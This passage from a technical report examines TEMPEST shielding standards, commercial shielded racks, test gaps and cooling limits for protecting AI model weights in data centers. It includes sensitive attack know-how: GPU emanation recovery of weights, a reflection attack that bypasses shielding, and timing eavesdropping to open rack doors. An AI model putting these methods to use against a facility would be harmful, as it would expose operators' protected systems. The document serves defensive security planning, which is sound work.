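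The NSA specification, 94-106, is older still. It calls for a review at least every three years, yet documents written in 2026 still cite the 1994 edition. That edition replaced NSA 65-6, from 1964. An undated NSA draft, 89-02, would have replaced both 65-6 and the foil specification, but 94-106 lists only 65-6 as superseded.

### What the NSA requires of a room

The NSA's specification leaves the size of the enclosure to the contract, so in principle it could apply to a cabinet or a whole building. But most of its details, such as those on doors, floor loads, ducts and wall coverings, assume a room inside a larger "parent" room. It sets no limit on heat. The buyer states how much heat the equipment, lights and people will give off, and the contractor has to supply ducts that do not restrict the air conditioner's airflow or weaken the shield.

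Testers measure magnetic and electric fields with two antennas directly opposite each other, one on each side of the wall, separated by 61 cm plus the thickness of the wall. For plane waves, the transmitting antenna stands at least 6 m from the enclosure where practical, and the receiving antenna can be as close as 5 cm to the wall. The NSA prefers the transmitter inside and the receiver outside, where an eavesdropper would be. Testers check all the way around each door frame, at every duct, filter and accessible joint, and at least once for every 180 square feet (17 m²) of surface. The lowest attenuation they measure counts as the attenuation of the enclosure.

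A single bad door seal can therefore make a room with perfect walls fail. But the list contains only 13 combinations of field and frequency, and none is between 1 and 10 GHz. The tests would miss a resonance or a filter dip between two test frequencies unless the government used its right to add more.

The contractor must also run each power filter at full load for ten hours before testing it, and the voltage drop across the filter must not exceed 2%. On a rack drawing 100 kW, a purely resistive 2% drop would turn 2 kW into heat inside the filter. The enclosure may connect to ground at only one point, and with that connection removed, its resistance to ground must be at least 10 megohms. A metal coolant pipe running unbroken from the enclosure to the building's pipework would violate this requirement by adding a second path to ground.

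The contractor also guarantees the attenuation for five years, with routine maintenance but without retightening bolts or reworking seams. This is demanding because all shielded rooms degrade, according to Krieger, who puts new foil rooms above 50 dB, new modular rooms above 100 dB and new welded rooms above 120 dB. USACE associates bolted construction with about 50 dB of maintained attenuation and recommends it for facilities that will last ten years or less or may have to move. It recommends welded steel for 100 dB over a long life. A bolted room that provides 100 dB at acceptance may therefore provide much less some years later.

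NAVFAC's template also requires the room to reach its attenuation with the power filters carrying current and the ventilation running, a condition that the calculations in the previous section would support. The room must do this without conductive tape, gaskets or cement, which rules out some of the easiest ways to repair a poor seam.

### What the military requires of a building

MIL-STD-188-125-1 applies to a whole facility. The shield must enclose everything the mission depends on, including the computers, power generation, power distribution and environmental control. Equipment that cannot work indoors, such as a radio antenna or an evaporative heat exchanger, may stand outside if it has its own protection. The facility must also generate enough protected power to keep running without the public grid.

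For an AI data center, that would mean putting the generators, pumps and switchgear for many megawatts inside the steel shield. The Department of Defense does not expect this of commercial owners. In its 1998 text, it reserves the full "low-risk" level of protection for military systems used in attack warning and retaliation. For other fixed facilities that need protection from a pulse, it encourages use of the standard as far as cost permits.

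The standard's design objectives are to have fewer than 20 pipe penetrations and fewer than ten ventilation duct penetrations in the shield, and to gather the pipes and long cables in one entry area away from the doors. These objectives suit one large shield far better than many small ones. Fifty shielded racks, each with a supply pipe and a return pipe, would have 100 pipe penetrations.

Each pipe has to act as a waveguide with a cutoff frequency of at least 1.5 GHz and provide at least 80 dB of attenuation at 1 GHz. By the formulas in the previous section, an air-filled pipe could be up to 117 mm across and would need about 0.4 m of metal length. The standard's cutoff frequency accounts for the material inside the tube, so the maximum diameter falls to about 13 mm for a pipe full of water, and anything wider needs an insert. Plastic hoses have to change to metal before they reach the shield,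 and the metal section may not have a plastic lining. If a pipe cannot comply, a designer may build a second shielded compartment around it just inside the wall, and the two barriers together must then meet the requirement.

People enter through two interlocked doors. The main entrance should be a corridor that acts as a waveguide, at least five times as long as the diagonal of its cross-section. A corridor 1.2 m wide and 2.1 m high would have to be about 12 m long. The corridor blocks low frequencies even with both doors open, so the doors need not meet the magnetic-field limit if the corridor's height and width are each no more than 2.44 m.

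Complying with this standard does not make a building safe from eavesdroppers. Its requirements stop at 1 GHz, and a pipe or vent with a cutoff of 1.5 GHz lets higher frequencies through. Modern chips produce plenty of signal at those frequencies. The Department of Defense notes that purposes other than pulse protection may need more attenuation than the standard requires.

The pulse test covers far more frequencies than the NSA's. Testers divide the shield into squares no more than 3.05 m on a side and measure each one at 380 or more frequencies, with the antennas in two orientations. A building 62 m square and 10 m high has about 680 such squares in its walls and roof, which require more than half a million readings, not counting tests of doors and pipes. Computer control makes this feasible. Testers include the floor only if they can reach both sides of it, and USACE points out that they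 cannot when the floor lies on the ground.

A shield can pass with some readings below the curve, as long as no three neighboring frequencies fall below it and no more than 10% of the readings in any tenfold band of frequency do. Of 150 readings between 100 MHz and 1 GHz, 15 could fall short by any amount. That tolerance makes sense for protection against a pulse, which spreads its energy over a wide band, but less sense for secrecy, because an eavesdropper can tune to the one frequency where the shield is weak.

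The two magnetic-field requirements in the table also differ by more than their decibel values. The antennas are 3.05 m apart in the military test and 61 cm apart in the NSA's. Metal reflects a magnetic field less well when the source is closer, so a shield that just reached 20 dB at 10 kHz in the military test would score lower in the NSA test, which requires 56 dB.

After construction, the government tests the facility again with its equipment working, and it repeats the shielding tests at least every seven years. Any new opening triggers a retest of the area around it. In an AI hall where operators replace racks and cooling connections every few years, retesting could become routine.

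### Intelligence rooms and who decides

US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. ICD 705, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence that took effect in 2010, governs these rooms, and builders follow a separate technical specification to carry it out. The two documents cover walls, alarms, access and soundproofing as well as TEMPEST measures.

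A SCIF does not always need radio-frequency shielding. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) explains that designs under ICD 705 often take advantage of the distance between the room and the edge of the site. A space designed to NSA 94-106 needs shielding on all six sides, with doors, filters and penetrations to match.

US military criteria in NAVFAC's *Command, Control, Computers, Communications, Cyber-Defense, Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (C5ISR) Facilities* (2024) direct the project team to work out the requirements for each sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) with the command that will use the room, its site security manager and the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, a government specialist in emanations. Two rooms with identical computers can therefore end up with different shielding if one is in the middle of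 a base and the other shares a wall with a private office.

Davis Construction's brochure *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* says new ICD 705 guidelines require every SCIF to have at least 40 dB of shielding from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. There are good reasons to doubt that this is a general rule. The brochure cites no paragraph of the official specification, refers to "new" guidelines in one place and "upcoming" changes in another, and lists a TEMPEST evaluation only "if applicable". A universal figure would also leave the TEMPEST authority much less to decide than the 2024 military criteria imply.

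The figure is also incomplete because it does not distinguish magnetic from electric fields. The brochure recommends foil behind drywall, and the NSA's specification for foil rooms requires only 20 dB against magnetic fields at 10 kHz. The claim may reflect a draft revision or a common contract term. An owner should ask the accrediting official for the requirement in writing before designing the shield to meet it.

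MIL-HDBK-232A, a US military handbook from 1987, compared closed cabinets, screen rooms and shielded facilities, which correspond roughly to the rack, room and building placements. It deals with keeping "red" equipment, which handles unencrypted secrets, apart from "black" equipment, which does not. The handbook predates 100 kW racks, but the first detailed proposal for AI still uses the terms red and black.

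### The SL5 draft

Outside classified settings, data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to address this. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from AI companies, released version 0.1 in March 2026. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware.

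It divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any system with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone, a hardened space built to the ICD 705 rules with some adaptations. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that power, air and fire-suppression lines do not break. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must stay shut and have radio and optical shielding. Radio shielding keeps signals from leaving the zone, and dedicated power conditioning guards against eavesdropping through the power line. Staff may not use wireless devices.

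The Red Zones contain Weight Enclaves, which hold the systems with direct access to the protected model weights. The draft calls for shielded rack enclosures that meet NSA 94-106 in these enclaves. Training, fine-tuning and answering users' requests all need direct access to the weights, so the requirement covers a great deal of equipment, including the hottest racks on the site as well as any storage.

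The draft gives no attenuation figure for the walls of a Red Zone. It requires shielding according to TEMPEST/1-92, which, as its title indicates, is a laboratory test for equipment. To convert that standard's emission limits into decibels of attenuation for a wall, a designer would need to know what the equipment emits and how far away a listener could be. The draft lists the TEMPEST zone classification for Red Zones as an open question, so that distance is undecided.

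The rack requirement has a number, but it appears in the draft's overview of the architecture. The detailed control on emanations, PE-19(1), deals only with Red Zones. Two further open questions in the appendix affect it directly:

- whether shielded racks need the full NSA 94-106 attenuation or a reduced specification;
- whether Weight Enclaves need physical isolation at the level of the rack, the room or the building.

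The isolation question covers who can get near the machines as well as shielding, but the answer would largely decide where the shield goes. If room-level isolation is enough, one shield around a hall could replace hundreds of shielded cabinets.

It would be hard to make a rack meet the full specification. To reach 100 dB at 10 GHz, the cabinet could have no gaps longer than about 0.05 mm, even under the more optimistic slot formula in the previous section. A reduced requirement of 50 dB up to 1 GHz, the plane-wave figure in the NSA's old foil specification, would allow gaps of between 0.5 and 8 mm, depending on the formula. Conductive gaskets can plausibly keep the gaps around a cabinet door within that range. The argument for the lower figure is that the rack already stands inside a shielded room on guarded land. The argument against it is that the combined attenuation of two shields is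 uncertain, and only the rack's 50 dB would protect against people with access to the room.

NSA 94-106 is also hard to apply to a cabinet. A rack is too small to hold a transmitter 6 m from its wall, so the plane-wave test would have to run with the transmitter outside and the receiver inside. IEEE 299 is not an easy substitute, since Krieger notes that its method for 20 to 300 MHz applies to enclosures at least 2 m in their smallest dimension, and a rack is about 0.6 m wide.

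A more serious weakness is that the NSA lets a contractor test one similar sample at the factory when the contract does not call for assembly on site. A rack maker could qualify a whole product line on one cabinet. The buyer would then have no measurement of the cabinets as installed, with coolant lines, fibers and power feeds attached by a different crew. An SL5 requirement to test every rack in place, or a random share of them, could close this gap.

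The draft barely covers pulse protection. Availability is one of its three security objectives, along with confidentiality and integrity, but its reference list includes no HEMP standard. An owner who followed the draft exactly could have well-shielded racks but chillers that stop during the first pulse. The draft does raise the question of how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire-suppression systems between separate Red Zones.

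The draft also has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the facility, instead of a government accreditor. It lists whether this gives meaningful assurance as another open question. For shielding, an outside test laboratory could supply some of the missing independence, since a second team can repeat attenuation measurements.

No later version appears to have settled these points. An apparently unofficial working copy, SL5 Task Force (2026), is dated June 4, 2026, but is still numbered version 0.1. Its *Open Questions* page lists the rack specification and the level of isolation as unresolved. In July 2026 Thiergart gave a talk titled "Security Level 5 - a new Overlay for Nation-State Secure Frontier AI Datacenters" at a NIST workshop on AI data center security (NIST, 2026). According to the March draft, SL5 might require an updated version of ICD 705 and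 additional overlays for AI data centers. The workshop agenda does not show whether the new overlay sets a figure for racks or rooms.

### RAND and NIST

The threat model behind SL5 comes from RAND, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists emanations among the many ways an attacker could steal weights. RAND urged companies to start investing at once, but the report is a guide to priorities, not a construction standard.

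RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility built only to run finished models. Its architecture depends on strict partitioning, one-way data links and protocols formally verified by mathematical proof. One-way optical links would suit a pod or room shield, as would the small number of links needed by a facility that never trains models.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-239, was open for public comment from July 27 to September 25, 2026. It covers access, management, computation and data storage, and leaves the site perimeter, the building and the control systems for power and cooling to a related initiative. Room and building shields therefore fall outside it, as do the filters and pipe fittings where power and coolant enter. NIST writes such guidelines for systems other than national security systems, and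 private companies may adopt them voluntarily, so a company that wants a shielded hall for its own models can choose its own attenuation figure unless a government contract sets one.

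## Laboratory tests of shielded chassis and racks

Nearly every server sits in a metal case inside a metal cabinet, but these enclosures do little to stop radio waves. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Shielding Effectiveness of a PC Case Using Three-Axis Electro-optic Sensors*, tested a desktop PC case with a mainboard, power supply and cables inside. They aimed radio waves between 1 and 4 GHz at the case from several directions and measured the field at its center with small optical sensors, because a metal antenna would have disturbed it. The case attenuated vertically polarized waves by 6.2 dB on average and horizontally polarized waves by 3.2 dB. In a chamber where waves arrived from all directions at once, the average was 7.6 dB. These averages mean that between a sixth and a half of the power still got in. The simulation model of the case had a plastic front panel, so an all-metal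 server case may do somewhat better.

*Evaluation of the Shielding Characteristics of a Commercial 19-inch Rack-Based Cabinet* (Chen et al., 2007) found that a working cabinet 40U high (one U is 44.45 mm of rack height) reduced emissions by roughly 5 to 10 dB. The modules inside had their own well-shielded cases, and the high-frequency emissions came mainly from current on the cables. Bringing the cables out through the top instead of the bottom made emissions at 627 MHz likely to exceed the regulatory limit for interference.

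Horvath and colleagues write that metal shielding would stop an eavesdropper at a distance, though they did not test a shield. Their data allows a rough estimate of how much one would help. At 1 m from a graphics card, with glass in between, they made 2 million recordings and tried to identify single weights, assuming they already knew the seven weights next to each one. Out of 5,106 candidate values, the correct one ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. If noise in the receiver is what limits the attack, the number of recordings needed rises in proportion to the power lost. A cabinet with 60 dB of shielding would then raise 2 million recordings to 2 trillion, which would take about 63 years at a thousand a second. A better antenna would shorten this time. A cabinet would not protect against someone who can open it and hold a probe over the chip.

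### Making a TEMPEST computer from a commercial one

A TEMPEST computer usually starts as a commercial product. Spectrum Control's *TEMPEST Hardened IT Equipment* describes a range based on machines from HP, Dell, Fujitsu and Intel. The converter keeps the mainboard and processor and rebuilds what surrounds them:

- **Seams.** A heavier metal case replaces the original, with conductive gaskets under the lid. According to the network equipment supplier Black Box, opening such a device takes a special torque wrench. Even pressure along a gasket is probably the reason, since a loose screw leaves a slot.
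- **Power.** A filter goes where the supply cable enters, and the converter may modify the power supply itself.
- **Air.** Metal honeycomb covers the vents.
- **Data.** Optical fiber replaces copper where possible. Where copper has to stay, IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* lists line filters and ferrite cores, which are pieces of magnetic ceramic that damp high-frequency currents on a cable.

The trade magazine Microwaves & RF describes a PC built to SDIP-27 Level A, NATO's strictest emission level. The PC has a standard mainboard, an Intel i7 processor, a power-line filter and optional fiber ports, in a case measuring 18.5 × 6.65 × 17.5 inches.

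None of these makers publishes speed tests of a machine before and after conversion, so the loss of performance is unknown. Buyers also have less choice of hardware. AYON CyberSecurity's *AY-Z370-GB-L1 TEMPEST Workstation* comes with Intel's eighth-generation processors, which date from 2017, and at most 64 GB of memory. Laboratories approve a particular configuration, so a maker who wants to offer a new processor has to expect more testing. The delay is tolerable for office work but matters more for AI, where a chip can lose much of its advantage in a year or two.

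Some buyers avoid having to shield a powerful computer at the desk by moving it away from there. ClearCube's *Full PC Experience with TEMPEST Security over IP* (2024) describes a terminal certified to TEMPEST Level 1 that has no operating system or storage of its own. It connects over an encrypted link to servers elsewhere, which hold any GPUs. This does not solve the problem for an AI company, because the servers are the machines it needs to protect.

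Shielded GPU servers are scarce. 7StarLake's *New IP65 Military GPU Server Powered by Intel® 6 Xeon® SoC* describes a sealed server with a single NVIDIA GPU that conducts its heat out through the case. The company cites a military standard for ruggedness but no TEMPEST level. Naval Postgraduate School's *NVIDIA DGX GB300* describes a rack-scale system in which one compute tray holds four GPUs and two CPUs. No TEMPEST-certified server of that class appears to be on public sale, though governments may have custom machines that are not advertised. The makers of TEMPEST computers do not publish power figures per unit.

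### Shielded racks on sale

Shielded cabinets are easier to buy, and their makers publish more about them. ETS-Lindgren, which also builds shielded rooms, offers several. Its *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026) covers an aluminum cabinet on casters, its *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026) covers a steel one sold only in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and its *Red Edge EMP Enclosure* describes a bolt-together system for protection against electromagnetic pulses. The other products in the table come from Spectrum Control's *EMSEC Cabinets*, Holland Shielding's *Shielded Racks* and Equipto Electronics' *Protect Ka Band Communications and Data with the Ka Shield*. All the figures come from the makers.

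| Product | Attenuation | Test or standard named | Size | Power and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS-Lindgren 5260 | 25 dB (magnetic) at 10 kHz; 90 dB from 30 MHz to 1 GHz; up to 100 dB at 10 GHz | None | 42U | One 120 V, 30 A supply; air vents, optional fans |
| ETS-Lindgren 5261-1 | 80 dB from 30 MHz to 1 GHz and at 5 GHz; 70 dB at 7 GHz; 60 dB at 10 GHz | IEEE 299, EN 50147-1 | 40U | Two 16 A filters; air vents, exhaust fans |
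| ETS-Lindgren Red Edge | At least 80 dB up to 10 GHz | MIL-STD-188-125 | 13U to 48U | Passive, forced air or liquid |
| Spectrum Control EMSEC | At least 60 dB from 100 MHz to 1 GHz; 100 dB up to 18 GHz on request | SDIP-27 test of the full rack, if required | 6U to 42U | Not given |
| Holland Shielding Level 2 | Over 120 dB, no frequency given | NSA 94-106 and MIL-STD-188-125 as applications | Over 42U | Honeycomb vents and power filters as options |
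| Equipto Electronics Ka Shield | Over 75 dB at 40 GHz | IEEE, NSA 94-106 | Custom | Honeycomb vents, custom cooling |

The 5260's attenuation varies considerably with frequency. It reaches 100 dB at 10 GHz but only 90 dB at 1 GHz, where the NSA's current room specification requires 100 dB. Against magnetic fields at 10 kHz it gives 25 dB, and the NSA requires 56 dB. It does match or exceed every figure in the NSA's old specification for foil-lined rooms, so, on attenuation alone, it could serve as an SL5 rack if the SL5 Task Force settles on a reduced requirement. For the full requirement, ETS-Lindgren also offers its 5230 series, which is closer to a small shielded room than to a cabinet. The company says the series gives NSA 94-106 protection, reaching 100 dB, in custom sizes large enough for a 42U rack.

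The 5261-1's attenuation falls by 20 dB between 5 and 10 GHz. ETS-Lindgren does not give the cell size of the air vents, but cells about half an inch wide would lose attenuation at roughly that rate as the frequency approached their cutoff of 13.9 GHz. The quarter-inch honeycomb common in shielded rooms stops attenuating at 27.7 GHz. The Ka Shield still gives 75 dB at 40 GHz, so its vent cells must be narrower than about 4.4 mm. Equipto sells the honeycomb in depths of 0.5, 0.625 and 1 inch.

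Some of the claims are too vague to use. Holland Shielding gives no frequency for its 120 dB figure. It also says its Level 1 rack weakens an incoming attack "up to 10.000 times", which is 80 dB if the factor applies to the field and 40 dB if it applies to the power.

### How laboratories test a cabinet

IEEE 299 defines attenuation as the difference in decibels between two readings. The tester records the signal from a transmitting antenna to a receiving antenna with nothing between them, then puts the shield between the same two antennas, closes the doors and records again. The result is the attenuation at that frequency and for that position of the antennas. For a cabinet, one small antenna goes inside and the other stands outside, and a careful tester repeats the reading at the doors, vents and cable panels.

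IEEE 299 covers enclosures at least 2 m in every dimension (IEEE, 2006), so a full-height rack is too narrow for it. The rack can also be too tall for IEEE 299.1, which covers enclosures between 0.1 and 2 m in every dimension (IEEE, 2013). The 5260 is 2.09 m high and 0.61 m wide, so neither standard covers it. The 5261-1 is exactly 2 m high, 1 m deep and 0.7 m wide, which puts it within IEEE 299.1, but ETS-Lindgren tests it to IEEE 299. The result may still be sound, but a buyer should ask where the antennas were placed. IEEE now lists both standards as inactive.

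Research laboratories often use a reverberation chamber instead, a metal room in which a large rotating paddle changes the pattern of reflections so that, over a full turn, waves reach the test object from every direction. Parker measured a brass box this way, averaging readings taken at 100 paddle positions, and then repeated the measurement with the box removed. The method finds the average attenuation, and it cannot miss a leak through an antenna being pointed at the wrong seam. It works only at frequencies high enough for many resonances to overlap, which for Parker's box meant above 3 GHz. The limit is lower for a rack because it is larger.

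### What the tests leave out

Most standards call for testing an enclosure empty. Dawson, Marvin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Meaning of Enclosure Shielding Effectiveness*, use the power-balance method to show how the contents change the result. Let σₜ be the effective area through which power leaks and σₐ the effective area of everything inside that absorbs power. In an enclosure large enough for its resonances to overlap, the attenuation as a power ratio is

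SE = 1 + σₐ / σₜ.

The same balance applies to a computer that radiates inside the enclosure, and the share of its power that escapes is 1/SE. σₜ describes the cabinet's leaks, while the other term depends on the walls, the test antenna and the equipment the owner installs.

Parker measured a brass box with a 200 mm square hole in one side. It gave 0 to 8 dB of shielding when empty, and mostly 12 to 14 dB with one absorbing panel inside, made to imitate a circuit board. Parker also found that boards stacked close together absorb less than the sum of what each absorbs alone, which limits the improvement.

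Cables can greatly reduce a cabinet's attenuation. If the servers in a rack absorb as much as a perfectly absorbing surface of 1 m², a 60 dB cabinet has a total leakage area of only 1 mm². Parker gives the area from which a well-matched antenna collects power in this kind of field as λ²/8π, or about 36 cm² at 1 GHz. If one unfiltered wire through the wall collects power that well inside and radiates all of it outside, the cabinet's attenuation falls to about 25 dB, however good its walls and doors are. Most wires are poorer antennas than that, but a test with blank cable panels still doesn't show how well a rack will shield with its cables connected. Holland Shielding warns buyers that every opening or cable will leak.

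The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2013) publishes a test for empty cabinets from 30 MHz to 3 GHz, but warns that it cannot replace final testing of the equipped enclosure. Spectrum Control similarly says that unmodified commercial equipment in its 60 dB cabinets can qualify for TEMPEST use only if the complete configuration passes a test, which the company offers to run. Testing the complete configuration gives a buyer the most useful evidence, but the result applies only to that set of equipment, and vendors are unlikely to publish results measured against secret limits.

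No maker in the table reports a test with the filters at full current and the equipment hot, although filters can lose attenuation under load. For the liquid-cooled Red Edge, ETS-Lindgren does not say whether the pipes held coolant during the test, and water lowers the frequency at which a pipe begins to leak radio waves. The data sheets also omit measurements after, say, a thousand door openings. At least one buyer evidently expects wear, since a tender on BidNet Direct, a site for public contracts, specifies three shielded 42U cabinets with door gaskets that staff can replace on site.

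The tests also leave out attackers who transmit. A chip's electrical impedance changes as its circuits switch, which alters how it reflects a radio wave beamed at it. *ShieldBypass* (2026) reports an experiment in which these reflections revealed what the hardware was executing, even though shielding had suppressed its ordinary emissions. According to the paper, engineers usually judge shields only against ordinary emissions. A strong cabinet should resist this attack better than a thin one because the wave has to cross the shield twice. The round trip weakens the signal by 160 dB for an 80 dB cabinet and by about 10 dB for an ordinary PC case. The attacker can make up part of the loss with a more powerful transmitter.

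### Power and heat ratings

The data sheets for these cabinets don't give heat ratings in kilowatts, but the electrical supply limits how much heat the equipment inside can produce. The 5260 has one 120 V, 30 A supply, which provides at most 3.6 kW. The two 16 A filters of the 5261-1 could together pass 7.4 kW at the European 230 V, or half that if the second feed is a spare. The cabinets in the BidNet tender have two filter positions for 10-gauge wire, which commonly carries 30 A, so they could draw about 12 kW in total at 208 V. The public figures therefore support air-cooled shielded racks of around 12 kW at most.

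There is no figure for liquid cooling. ETS-Lindgren offers it on the Red Edge but does not state a capacity. nVent's *Optimized Efficiency at Minimal Cost of Ownership* mentions versions of an in-rack cooler that are shielded against ordinary interference. 7StarLake's *MILRAC-100* is a military server cabinet with liquid-to-air cooling, and the maker cites the military interference standard MIL-STD-461 but no TEMPEST rating.

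Current AI racks far exceed this range. Dell sells liquid-cooled racks of 40 to more than 80 kW, and the densest systems exceed 100 kW. A 100 kW rack would need 28 supplies like the 5260's. No shielded cabinet on sale appears to have a published rating at AI density. Weight is a smaller obstacle. The 5260 holds 1,361 kg and Holland Shielding's strongest cabinets hold 1,400 kg, while Supermicro's *Your Data Center Starts Here* lists frames for AI systems that support 2,500 kg.

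Makers could probably close much of the gap, since shielded rooms already use larger filters and pipes. They could also adopt the closed air cooling used in some unshielded products. HPE sells a system that circulates air between the servers and a water-cooled heat exchanger and removes up to 150 kW from as many as four racks. Dell combines cold plates with an enclosed heat exchanger on the rear door and says the rack captures all of its heat. A shield around such a rack would need no honeycomb for its main airflow, only metal pipes for the coolant. Makers would still have to build a shielded version and test it at full load.

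### Copper links, busbars and coolant manifolds

The trays of a rack-scale AI machine share copper data links, a busbar (a thick metal conductor that delivers power) and manifolds that supply and remove coolant, all of which run up the back of the rack. A shield around the whole rack does not alter any of them.

Shielding each tray separately would interrupt all the copper links among the GPUs. GIGABYTE lists their total bandwidth as 130 terabytes a second in NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell Ultra system. An ordinary filter cannot protect these links, because it would remove the fast signals that carry the data. Replacing them with fiber would take about 650 optical links, each carrying 800 gigabits a second in each direction, with a transceiver at both ends. The alternative is to enclose the copper in metal joined to every tray. The trays and cabling would then form a single shield, which would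 have to seal again each time someone reinserted a tray.

Power and coolant are less difficult, but shielding each tray would take more parts than shielding the rack. Each of the 18 compute trays would need a filter for its full current, which would be 120 A for a tray that took 6 kW from a 50 V busbar. Each tray would also need two coolant fittings that keep the shield continuous, so the compute trays alone would need 36 fittings, compared with two for the rack.

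Most shielded cabinets come with a standard 19-inch frame inside, but Dell and others deliver AI racks as complete units with the busbar and manifolds already in place, so moving the equipment into a different frame would mean rebuilding the machine. A shielded box around the finished rack avoids that but takes up more floor space. Holland Shielding's Level 2 enclosure, for example, is 1,172 mm wide, nearly twice the width of the 5260.

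### Access for repair

The 5260 and the 5261-1 have shielded doors at the front and back, which AI racks need because staff pull trays out at the front and reach the cables and coolant lines from behind. Opening either door removes most of the shielding from the whole rack. To replace one tray of four GPUs, the operator has to either stop all 72 GPUs in the rack or keep the others running and rely on the room's walls for shielding during the repair.

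In a large cluster, at least one rack is routinely open. If staff open each rack for two hours a month, any one rack is open only 0.3% of the time, but in a cluster of 100 racks, with repairs falling at random, at least one is open about a quarter of the time. An eavesdropper who needs only one rack and can wait gets regular opportunities unless the operator halts each machine before opening it.

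Even with the door closed, dirt on the gasket, a cable caught in the frame or a latch that is not fully engaged can leave a slot in the shield that nobody can see. The makers' fixes are mostly mechanical, such as the four-point lock on the Ka Shield and the progressively tightening latches on the Red Edge. These do not measure how many decibels of shielding the closed cabinet provides, so someone has to measure the rack again, at least around the door, before protected work resumes.

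## Calculations of heat and power for shielded AI racks

A shielded enclosure must release about as much heat as it draws in power, and the shielded cabinets on sale appear to handle at most about 12 kW. AI racks shipping in late 2026 draw 11 to 20 times as much.

### How much power a rack draws

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a 72-GPU rack that began shipping in 2025, has a thermal design power (the figure engineers size the cooling for) of 135 kW according to Lenovo and 132 kW according to HPE. Both companies put its short peaks at about 155 kW, and HPE advises data centers to provide 192 kW of supply per rack.

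The successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is now in full production. NVIDIA lists the rack's maximum power as 227 kW, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for up to 240 kW. A standard rack holding eight smaller Rubin systems reaches almost the same power, about 225 kW according to NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*.

| Rack | Power | Heat to liquid | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 132 kW | 115 kW | Shipping since 2024 |
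| GB300 NVL72 | 132 to 135 kW | About 118 kW | Shipping since 2025 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 to 240 kW | All of it, by design | In full production |
| Kyber | 600 kW | Liquid-cooled, share not given | Due in 2027, reportedly 2028 |

Kyber is NVIDIA's next rack design. Data Center Dynamics reported the 600 kW figure from a speech by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the company's 2025 conference. The rack was then called NVL576, apparently because NVIDIA counted each of the four large chips in a package as a GPU. NVIDIA now describes Kyber as a rack of 144 GPUs and uses the name NVL576 for eight ordinary-sized racks linked together.

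The Kyber rack's release date is disputed. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, cited a report by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that problems with a large circuit board in the rack had caused the delay. A day later, Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reported that NVIDIA denied it. Either way, NVIDIA is planning power supplies for racks of 1 MW or more, and a shielded building will probably outlast several generations of racks.

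These maximum figures matter more for a small shield than for a large one. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 556 racks, into a 100 MW site. At 227 kW each, the racks alone would draw 126 MW, so the design relies on software that moves power away from racks that are not using it. NVIDIA tells builders to size the power supply and cooling at each rack for the maximum, and the site's water loop for a lower setting. A rack shield therefore has to handle the full 227 kW, while a building shield has to handle an average of about 180 kW per rack, including networking and cooling equipment.

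### Carrying the heat away in air

To remove a power P, air has to flow at a rate

Q = P / (ρ c ΔT),

where ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³), c is its heat capacity (about 1,005 J/kg·K) and ΔT is how much the air warms on its way through. For a 130 kW rack and a rise of 15 K, this gives 7.2 cubic meters a second.

In a shielded rack, all of that air has to pass through honeycomb panels at the front and back. At 2.5 m/s, a common speed for air through vents, each panel would need an area of 2.9 m². GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a rack 600 mm wide and 2,300 mm high, so a door covers 1.38 m², and the frame and gasket leave at most about 1.3 m² for the honeycomb. Each panel would therefore need more than twice the available area.

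Faster air removes more heat, and the honeycomb resists the flow very little. By the standard formulas for flow in short tubes, a clean panel with quarter-inch cells an inch deep lowers the air pressure by about 4 pascals at 2.5 m/s and about 10 pascals at 5 m/s, while server fans typically work against a few hundred pascals. Doubling the depth of the cells doubles their attenuation in decibels but raises the pressure drop at 2.5 m/s only to about 5 pascals. Dust increases the pressure drop over time, so staff have to clean the panels, and a clogged one may go unnoticed until the servers slow down.

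The area of the door therefore limits the cooling. Air moving at 2.5 m/s through 1.3 m² of honeycomb can remove 59 kW, or about 44 kW if hinges, latches and a wide gasket frame leave only 70% of the door open. At 5 m/s, roughly the highest speed that designers of shielded rooms accept because of noise, air through a full door could remove 118 kW. But the servers' fans would then have to pull 6.5 m³/s through tightly packed trays, and the room would have to deliver that much cold air to every rack. An air-cooled shielded rack probably stops being practical between 40 and 60 kW.

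That is more than enough for ordinary computing. Elliott's *Aligning the AI High Performance Computing infrastructure with the ANSI/TIA-942 Ratings* gives the usual capacity of air-cooled racks as up to 15 kW. A 15 kW rack needs a third of a square meter of honeycomb on each side, about a quarter of the door.

### Carrying the heat away in liquid

A liter of water absorbs about 3,400 times as much heat as a liter of air for the same rise in temperature. Removing 130 kW with a 10 K rise takes about 190 liters of water a minute, by the same formula. A pipe with a 40 mm bore carries that flow at 2.5 m/s, so the opening in the shield is less than a two-thousandth of the area air would need.

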